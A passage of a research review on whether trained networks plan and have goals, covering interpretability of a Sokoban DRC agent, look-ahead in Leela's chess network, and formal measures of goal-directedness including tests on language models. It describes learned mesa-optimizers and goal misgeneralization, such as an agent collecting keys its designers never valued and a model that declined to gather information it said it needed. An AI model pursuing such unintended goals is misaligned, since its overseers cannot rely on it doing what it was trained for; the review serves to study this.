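In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary model-free algorithm to train a network on Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game or a search routine. The network, called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one move to the next. Its best-known form has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer has the same layout as the board, with its own activations for every square.

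Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model of the world. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly would count as planning under such a definition. They judged planning by its effects instead. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar puzzles, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time.

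They compared the DRC with other networks, including some whose designers had built in the structure of a planning algorithm. After a billion steps of training, the results on new levels were:

| Network | Planning structure built in | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep feedforward network) | None | 96% |
| I2A | Forward simulation | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 57% |
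| Value Iteration Network | Dynamic programming | 56% |

The DRC also worked on levels with seven boxes after training on four. Its performance fell by 3.5 percent, compared with 34 percent for I2A in a similar test. When the researchers made the DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the delay.

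The benefit from standing still is the strongest hint of planning among these results, because the network received no new information during the delay. But behaviour alone can't establish whether the network plans. Each run through the layers might apply a few more rules of thumb, and with enough of these rules, the network could do better when given more time without forming anything that resembles a plan.

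### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC agent to find out whether it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value is "never" if the agent won't make that move again.

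They trained probes to extract these facts. Each probe read only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square, and had just 160 adjustable numbers. The probes still predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that read the board directly, so most of the computation behind the predictions happened in the network rather than in the probe. Plotted on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels the agent started with an obvious route that didn't work and replaced it with a longer one that did. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plan matched its eventual moves more and more closely.

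Then they rewrote the plan. A probe has 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding those weights to a square's activations should make the network represent that answer there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here g stands for the activations at square (x, y), and w_k for the probe's weights for answer k. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and also added the weights for a direction that pointed toward the long route.

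Depending on the layer edited, the agent then solved 90 to 99 percent of the walking levels by the long route, and 56 to 81 percent of the pushing levels. Comparable edits with random weights worked in about 30 percent of the walking levels and 4 to 32 percent of the pushing levels. An edit counted as a success only if the agent completed the level by the worse route, which would be unlikely if the edit had merely damaged the network.

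These were hand-made levels, with 25 designs of each type that the researchers rotated and reflected. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels, with a stricter definition of what they were looking for. A network causally represents a plan if a simple probe m satisfies

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

and goes on satisfying it after someone edits the network. In words, the probe takes the network's present activations, z_t, and a possible later state of the puzzle, s_k, and predicts what the agent will do there, a_k. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90 percent of moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49 percent of cases on average. The figure rose to 82 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and required only one to work.

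The edits seemed to work only when they didn't push a box into an obviously hopeless position. If the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. An agent that merely played back a stored sequence could not recover like this.

The same study explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching any box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these cycles and concluded that most give the network more time to plan. The decoded plan was less accurate than usual when a cycle began, and it improved faster during the cycle than at comparable moments. Six enforced pauses at the start of a level eliminated about three-quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers retrained the agent with the option to stand still for a smaller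 penalty, it replaced many of its circling steps with pauses. Training had therefore produced a network that delays irreversible moves while its plan is still poor.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to trace how the same network makes its plans, and found they no longer needed probes. The network's three layers contain 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 58 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by about 10 percent.

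The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It detects the boxes, the targets and the agent, and activates the path channels on a few squares next to them. This creates short path segments that lead away from boxes and toward targets.
2. Learned connections, the "plan extension kernels", lengthen each segment one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
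3. Walls and other boundaries contribute negative numbers, which stop a path from running through them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative numbers spread back along it and weaken it. An alternative can then grow from an earlier junction.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one soon wins.
6. The network copies the box's route into the channels for the agent's own movement, which also find a way to the box. Other channels then pick out the direction on the agent's current square, and that becomes its move.

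After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the step the agent has just taken, and the process continues from the rest of the plan. A second set of channels stores moves more than about ten steps away, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

The researchers tested several of these steps by breaking them. In one level, a path ran into a wall and the network backed out of the path. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network's plan ran straight through the wall instead. In another level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but one took over within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

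Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed the same main parts. In the original network, the mechanism for choosing between directions had appeared by 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total. The plan extension kernels also encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game. The network learned this during training, even though textbooks call the training algorithm model-free.

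### Does the Sokoban network search?

In 2024 the group had concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had seen it revise its plan, but had not found two plans present at once or a mechanism for comparing them. A probe for the value of a plan had failed. The thinking time that helped with a level was also unrelated to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

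A year later, the same researchers found competing routes side by side in the same network, along with the mechanism that selects one. This reversed their earlier conclusion, which they had called tentative. Such caution is needed because investigators who don't find search in a policy may have been looking for the wrong kind.

The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and an agentic one because it takes actions in pursuit of a goal. The case that the network searches is good, since it generates candidate routes, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest. The appendix lists the parts that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of what actions do, a rule for what to explore next and a value function for the final choice. It argues that the network has a version of each.

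The objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels double as a value function, because targets supply positive numbers, obstacles supply negative ones, and the network follows the stronger route. But these numbers don't measure what training rewarded. Every step cost the agent 0.1 in reward, so a value function should score shorter routes higher, and these numbers don't depend on length. The network usually finds short routes because they take less time to grow and therefore connect first.

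The researchers showed this with a level where a box could take a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both routes drawn in, except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer route. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, it chose the short one.

The race between routes resembles breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores outward from a starting point and stops at the first route that reaches the target. Computer scientists call this search even though it doesn't calculate a score for each route, which helps answer the objection that a race between routes doesn't evaluate them. The algorithm's objective is a simple test of whether a route arrives. The Sokoban network has something similar in the signals that spread from the targets, and on that reading it meets the 2019 definition. Those who take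 "explicitly represented" to mean a separate quantity that one could read out and replace will think it falls short.

The researchers can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes which plan it picks, regardless of which plan is best. So heuristics may determine some of the important choices. This fits the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that search inside networks would be messy, although the core of this algorithm is cleaner than that post suggested.

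Either way, the network is a bad example of a policy that acts without search. Model-free training produced it and its weights are frozen, but it does much of its optimizing when it chooses an action. It is unclear how far this extends to other policies, because Sokoban rewards planning heavily and a network with the same layout as the board is well suited to representing routes on it. Bush and colleagues report similar signs in another game, a small version of Pac-Man, but say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

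### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of a more general architecture. It studies the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the tree search that normally surrounds it. The network is a transformer, like current language models, and assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in one pass through 15 layers.

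The researchers wanted positions where simple heuristics would fail, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, which allows a rook to deliver checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move while it is still computing the knight's move.

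To check, the researchers altered each position slightly, in a way that affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They ran the network on both positions, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this lowers the probability the network gives the correct move, that square held information it needed. The square where the player would move on their next turn was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing those of the most important unrelated square would lower it to only about 37 percent.

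Inside the transformer, components called attention heads move information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the immediate move. Blocking this single connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the later move's landing square sharply reduced the odds of the correct move in 60 percent of puzzles. A simple probe identified the later move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

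These tests show that the network uses its own future moves to choose the present one, at least in difficult tactical positions that it gets right. They don't measure how often it does so in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle, and they say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which one might call search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences, although this varies a lot from one position to another. That brings the network closer to search. But a network could hold information about two lines and still choose its move some other way, so one would also need to show that it evaluates the lines and that the evaluation decides the move.

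A planning mechanism inside a network may not always control what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed there or had worked normally and then been overridden. The paper's subtitle gives its conclusion, that learned priors override look-ahead.

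On this evidence, Leela's network looks ahead and may compare alternatives, but nobody has located an objective that it uses to score them, so it would be premature to call it an optimizer in the 2019 sense. Unlike the Sokoban agents, Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version of itself. This makes it close to the imitator of a planner that Guez and colleagues had imagined five years before, and it evidently uses some of the planner's own methods to imitate it.

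The finding also affects how to interpret the "searchless" chess player of Ruoss and colleagues, which reached grandmaster strength on Lichess. "Searchless" means that the program around the network does no search. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela's in architecture and strength, and may have learned to look ahead or search internally. A network that plays well without built-in search may not be relying on heuristics alone, so the chess networks give weaker support than they seemed to for Shah and Barnett's idea that heuristics alone might make a system dangerously capable.

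### What the number of layers allows

The fixed number of layers in a feedforward network limits how long a chain of reasoning can be in a single pass, but not how many chains the network can follow at once. If each chess position offers about 30 legal moves, there are roughly 27,000 possible sequences of three moves, and a wide enough network could in principle examine many of them in parallel. Within each sequence, however, it must represent a move before it can work out what follows from it.

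Looking ahead to the player's next turn takes up most of the layers in Leela's network. The later move's square matters most around the tenth and eleventh layers, the head in the twelfth passes the information back, and the square of the immediate move matters most only after that. If the network really processes positions seven moves ahead, it has about two layers for each move, which leaves little room to follow a line to its end, reject it and start on another.

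Leela's network also seems to have learned the same operation many times, as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted networks that can't reuse a layer would have to. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that follow the knight's move, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's, spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers. Many of these heads probably do simpler jobs too, but having so many lets the network apply the rules of movement at almost any stage.

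Recurrence relaxes the limit in two ways. A recurrent network can run the same layers several times before it acts, and it can keep an unfinished plan and continue it at the next step, whereas a feedforward network would have to start again from the board at every move. In the Sokoban network, the plan extension kernels extend a path by one square per layer, so nine layers can add at most about nine squares. On a large level, paths took around four steps to grow seven to ten squares from each end.

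Guez and colleagues compared different ways of arranging the nine layers. A network with nine separate layers learned more slowly at first than one that ran three layers three times, but it eventually solved slightly more medium-difficulty levels (94 percent against 91.5). Running a single layer nine times was less effective. All of these networks kept their memory between moves, so the comparison only covers the computation before each move. Memory isn't strictly necessary, since the feedforward ResNet solved 96 percent of ordinary levels without it, and Bush and colleagues present evidence that a ResNet can also plan in Sokoban.

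Recurrence also doesn't give a network unlimited foresight. The Sokoban agent had trained on ten-by-ten grids, including the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layers so that it could handle larger boards, then tested it on long zig-zag corridors. It solved corridors on boards up to 15 squares across and failed on anything larger, however much computing time it had. They later found that the numbers in the path channels faded as a path grew, because training had never required longer paths. Making the relevant connections 20 percent stronger was enough to solve boards up to 25 squares across. The network had therefore failed because its learned algorithm was fitted to the training puzzles, not because it lacked time.

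### Foraging agents and language models

In Sokoban and chess, the agent sees the whole board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies model-free agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it, and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food in one place runs out and returns later, so it helps the agent to remember where it has been.

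The agents, which had a recurrent network and no separate map or world model, first explored in widening loops, then switched to direct trips back to places where they had found food. When choosing between these places, they favoured ones where they had eaten less and took account of earlier encounters with predators. Replacing the recurrent part with a feedforward network made them perform considerably worse.

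To measure how far ahead the agents plan, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained decoders to predict an agent's future position from its current activations, and compared the decoders' errors with those of a guess based on average movement. As in the corridor example, accurate predictions may not be evidence of planning, because an agent that usually keeps walking in the same direction has a predictable future position whether or not it has planned a route. In some of the experiments, the researchers also trained the network to report its own position, which makes information about location easier to find. Their framework relies on decoding and on adding or removing that extra training, and neither tests whether the agent would follow a plan that had been rewritten inside the network. The researchers call the behaviour "planning-like", which seems right. Choosing among remembered places suggests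 that the agents compare alternatives, but a learned rule that reacts to hunger and memory could produce the same choices, so these results don't establish that the agents are optimizers.

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and are trained to predict the next one, but they could still gain from planning further ahead. Someone writing a rhymed couplet, for example, does better to choose a rhyme before starting the second line, because the rest of the line has to lead up to it. Taufeeque and colleagues cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for mechanistic evidence that a model represents future words when it writes poetry. They cite similar evidence from a simple block-stacking task.

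Pal and colleagues (2023) showed that future tokens can be partly decoded from a language model's activations. Jenner and colleagues point out that the study didn't focus on whether this information affects the token the model is about to produce. The 2025 work on Claude is based on causal effects, but each of its explanations applies to one particular prompt, whereas the account of the Sokoban network comes from the weights and covers every level. So there is good reason to think that a language model can prepare for a later word within a single pass, but not that it does so generally, or that it chooses among possible continuations by scoring them against an objective.

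Another line of research matches the wording of the 2019 definition more closely. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers can perform linear regression on examples in their input, which means finding the line or plane that fits the examples with the least error. This is optimization with an objective, but as Taufeeque and colleagues note, it isn't agentic, because the network is fitting data rather than choosing actions to bring something about. A network can therefore contain an optimizer without pursuing a goal in the world.

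## Is it enough that a goal predicts what the policy does?

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. It doesn't matter how the system computes that behaviour, so if a network that searches and a network that runs on heuristics act alike, either both have a goal or neither does. Nobody has found an objective that Leela's chess network uses to score its moves, but on this account we could still say that the network wants to win.

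### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance and contrasts it with two others. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, gives an example of each. We take the physical stance toward the weather when we predict it from the laws of physics. We take the design stance toward a computer when we assume it will do what someone built it to do. We take the intentional stance toward an animal when we assume it is rational and has goals and beliefs relevant to them. People do this constantly because it works. Someone playing against the "searchless" chess network can't calculate its next move by hand from its millions of weights, but can predict many of its replies by asking which move would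 help it win.

Dennett, in *True Believers*, describes two opposing views of what it is to have a belief. A realist thinks that asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus, which is a fact about their insides that outsiders can make educated guesses about. An interpretationist thinks it is more like asking whether they have style or talent. Dennett combines parts of both views. He holds that there are facts about what people believe, but that we can confirm them only by checking whether predictions based on those beliefs succeed. Protevi (2016), in notes for a philosophy course, points out that other philosophers usually call Dennett an instrumentalist. A realist about goals would look for one inside the policy, while Dennett would check how well attributing the goal predicts what the policy does.

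The intentional stance is perhaps too easy to apply, since Dennett allows that we can take it even toward a thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition, that the goal must unite behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in different ways in response to many sights and smells. Probably no single physiological explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else, but they share the goal of getting food. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains every case in which it closes the switch. The stored rule in the five-cell corridor also fails, because "go right" covers everything it does.

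### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Any system fits both kinds of description, so they ask which kind predicts it better. If an observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is an agent after a sequence of actions τ:

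$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau)+M_d(\tau)}$$

M_g(τ) is the probability of those actions averaged over every agent the observer considers, meaning every goal and every error rate. M_d(τ) is the corresponding average over devices. Averaging penalizes vagueness because a set of descriptions that could fit any behavior gives little probability to what happened.

One of Orseau and colleagues' examples is an amortized policy, AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level without tree search. They describe it as possibly "entirely reactive", but still think it strongly invites the intentional stance. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. A falling stone is the opposite case, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. They consider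 a thermostat borderline, since its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

The calculation was tried on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices considered react only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Each agent heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. Each number in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

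| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Set off toward one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
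| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The trip to the blue balloon shows that a system can be clumsy and still count as an agent. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicts the wall-follower better than a goal of avoiding walls does. Barnett's key-collector, which follows a wall until it sees a key and then heads for it, would presumably look like a device at first and an agent later.

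In the corridor, this method produces a tie. Suppose the device hypothesis is that the system goes right with some fixed probability, and the agent hypothesis is that it takes the best step toward cell 5 with some fixed probability. The observer treats every value of either probability as equally likely. The best step toward cell 5 is always to go right, so the two hypotheses make identical predictions. Both give a probability of 1/4 to three moves right from cell 2, so seeing those moves doesn't help the observer choose between them. The planner makes the same moves as the stored rule, so the result for the planner is also a tie.

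The results depend on the observer's assumptions. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only if the observer allows that agents can change goals. Otherwise, its agent score would be 92.1, which is worse than its device score.

A deeper difficulty arises when the observer considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. One such program is an interpreter that takes a description of any agent and works out what that agent would do, so a device description never needs to be much longer than the best agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, but then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning. To compensate, they propose penalizing complicated goals more heavily.

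Orseau and colleagues accept all this and call their probability subjective. That is awkward for Christiano's definition of alignment, because two observers could know everything about a network and still disagree about whether it is trying to do anything.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a policy's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome,

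$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}\in\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

The parts are as follows:

- D is a decision, **Pa**_D is the information it can depend on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options.
- π^maxent is a model of how something pursuing U would behave. For each level of success at U, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The set Π contains these models for every level, so a system doesn't have to be good at pursuing U to count as pursuing it.
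- The first logarithm scores the model's prediction of the decision, and the second scores a random guess.
- 𝔼_π averages over what the policy really does, and the maximum picks the model that predicts it best.

For a single decision d in situation s, the models have a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s])}$$

When β is 0, the model chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the better option more and more reliably.

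MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that can go left or right and sees which side the cheese is on. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, a model with an unlimited β predicts it perfectly and scores ln 1 = 0. A random guess scores ln ½, about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model scores −0.50 and the MEG falls to 0.19.

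Each choice in the corridor is also between two options. If U is the discounted reward, going right is the single best move in every cell. "Always go right" then scores ln 2 per decision, the highest possible score for a choice between two options, or about 2.08 for three decisions starting from cell 2. The planner gets the same scores because the formula depends on the policy's action probabilities but not on how the policy computes them.

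The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a high score partly reflects how much evidence was available. The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A rule that always went left in the corridor would get the maximum score for the goal of reaching cell 5, because a model with a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues say one could fix this by making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

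### Not trying and not being able

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 whether it has little interest in cheese or can't see well. Christiano's definition of alignment depends on this difference between motivation and ability, because an assistant who fails through lack of ability is still aligned.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compare a model with what it could have done, not with the best possible performance:

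$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

R_π is the model's result on the task, R_π₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_π_c* is the result that a system with the model's capabilities, c, would get by using them fully. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, the model could reach 16.8 cm if it used all its skill at measuring blocks, and it actually reaches 15.9 cm. Its score is (15.9 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.5. A model that was better at measuring might have reached 17 cm, but that doesn't lower this model's score.

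The researchers estimated capabilities by breaking each task into parts and testing the parts separately. They used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a measuring tool that gave noisy readings but could be used as often as the model liked. There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
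| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Also build the two towers, with some moves going wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia as distractions |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they appeared to fall somewhat short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

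A model could perform poorly on a task and still be highly goal-directed. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they carried out a plan as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o carried out a plan almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower.

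To check whether a longer conversation confused the models, the researchers took the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. The models also kept roughly the same ranking across all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

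That looks a lot like the difference between not trying and not being able, but this interpretation holds only if the model understands how the parts fit together and the parts demand less motivation than the whole. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that skips measurements could instead be trying hard to finish quickly or keep its answers short, because its developers may have trained it to do so.

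The method suits systems that accept instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise treats capability as a confounder for behavioural measures. It reports that its agent coped with changes to the environment that left the difficulty the same, but that irrelevant cues resembling goals affected its behaviour. But nobody can ask the stored rule in the corridor to perform part of its task. If its only capability is going right, it always uses that capability fully, and we would learn nothing from a perfect score.

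### An objective for every behaviour

One can write a behavioral objective for anything, even a brick. On Dennett's account, every system therefore has a goal unless something excludes these trivial objectives.

MEG faces the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if we allow complicated enough utility functions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. They avoid this by considering only utility functions over other things, such as the states of the environment that the actions affect. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

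Whether the bottle cap counts as having a goal depends on what we compare the goal's predictions with. If the cap has only one option, holding the water in, its maximum MEG is ln 1 = 0. But if someone lists "leak" as a second option that the cap never takes, it scores 0.69 with respect to keeping water in the bottle, as much as the mouse that always finds the cheese. The cap is excluded if the goal has to predict better than a mechanical explanation, not just better than chance, because "a rigid disc stays where someone screwed it on" predicts the same thing without mentioning a goal. Dennett requires a goal to predict better than the alternatives, and those have to include good mechanical explanations.

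By that standard, many amortized policies have goals. A human trying to predict a chess network's next move gets no help from its weights but a lot from assuming that it wants to win. Barnett's small lunar lander also qualifies, though less clearly. The corridor rule is a borderline case, like the thermostat.

A complexity penalty can't distinguish between two goals that are equally simple and predict equally well. When every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" both predict the maze agent's behaviour perfectly and get the same MEG. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that, if a policy's actions affect its reward only through the states it reaches, the policy is at least as goal-directed toward those states as toward the reward. So an agent's behaviour can fit the goal of reaching a place just as well as the goal of getting the reward there.

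The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the one the designer had in mind. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a grid in which the agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they widened the region, MEG with respect to the true reward fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they had the algorithm find the best-fitting utility function instead, MEG stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the region and so looked as if it was trying to reach only those squares.

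### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of behaviour is enough for intelligence. He defended "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible circumstance, and only one of them might be intelligent.

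His example is a machine built to pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many sensible conversations could fit into it. He supposes that programmers write them all down. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It responds sensibly to anything the judge types, but it only retrieves stored answers.

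The corridor rule is a tiny version of this machine, with four entries. If Block is right about intelligence, a table that produces goal-directed behaviour may likewise not be trying to do anything. But Block doesn't require intelligent systems to work like humans. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes certain kinds of processing, but it doesn't make search a requirement.

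One reply is that the machine could never exist. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, introduces a paper in which he makes this case. A rough calculation makes the reply plausible. If the judge could say any of 1,000 things at each of 40 turns, the table would need to cover 10¹²⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A system that passes a long test must therefore do something other than look up answers. The same reasoning applies to the chess networks, which have far too few weights to store an answer for every position they might meet. But the reply does not rule out a table for the corridor, which would fit on a scrap of paper. It also does not address Block's philosophical claim, which concerns what intelligence is rather than what anyone could build.

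One could also attribute the machine's goals to the programmers who compiled the table, since they decided what would be sensible to say and the machine only repeats it. This account fits a policy cloned from an expert fairly well, but not the agent that keeps collecting useless keys, because nobody involved wanted keys for their own sake. Training rewarded opening chests, and the designers wanted whatever that reward was supposed to stand for. So if the agent has a goal of collecting keys, that goal is its own and not its designers'.

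Another reply is that retrieval may be the wrong thing to look at, because a table could be the precomputed version of an intelligent program. It would be as intelligent as the program until it ran out of entries. This is close to amortization. If a planner worked out the best move in every corridor cell and wrote the moves down, the list would contain the results of its reasoning but couldn't produce new answers if the reward moved. Dennett and those who want more than prediction disagree about whether that is a loss of the goal itself or only of flexibility.

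### What behaviour leaves open

Block mentions an older argument, from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, against defining mental states by behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take one if they think it is a tube of axle grease. A person's behaviour depends on their beliefs and desires together, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal either. For the same reason, observers can't tell whether Barnett's lander has a wrong goal or a mistaken belief.

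Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much this matters for prediction. They assume that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility according to some internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's decisions in the environment where observers have watched it. They then ask what the AI would do in a new environment.

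Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of recovery. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree exactly about what happens to ordinary patients under either treatment. Then the hospital gives everyone a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The two models now predict different chances of a good outcome:

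| World model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
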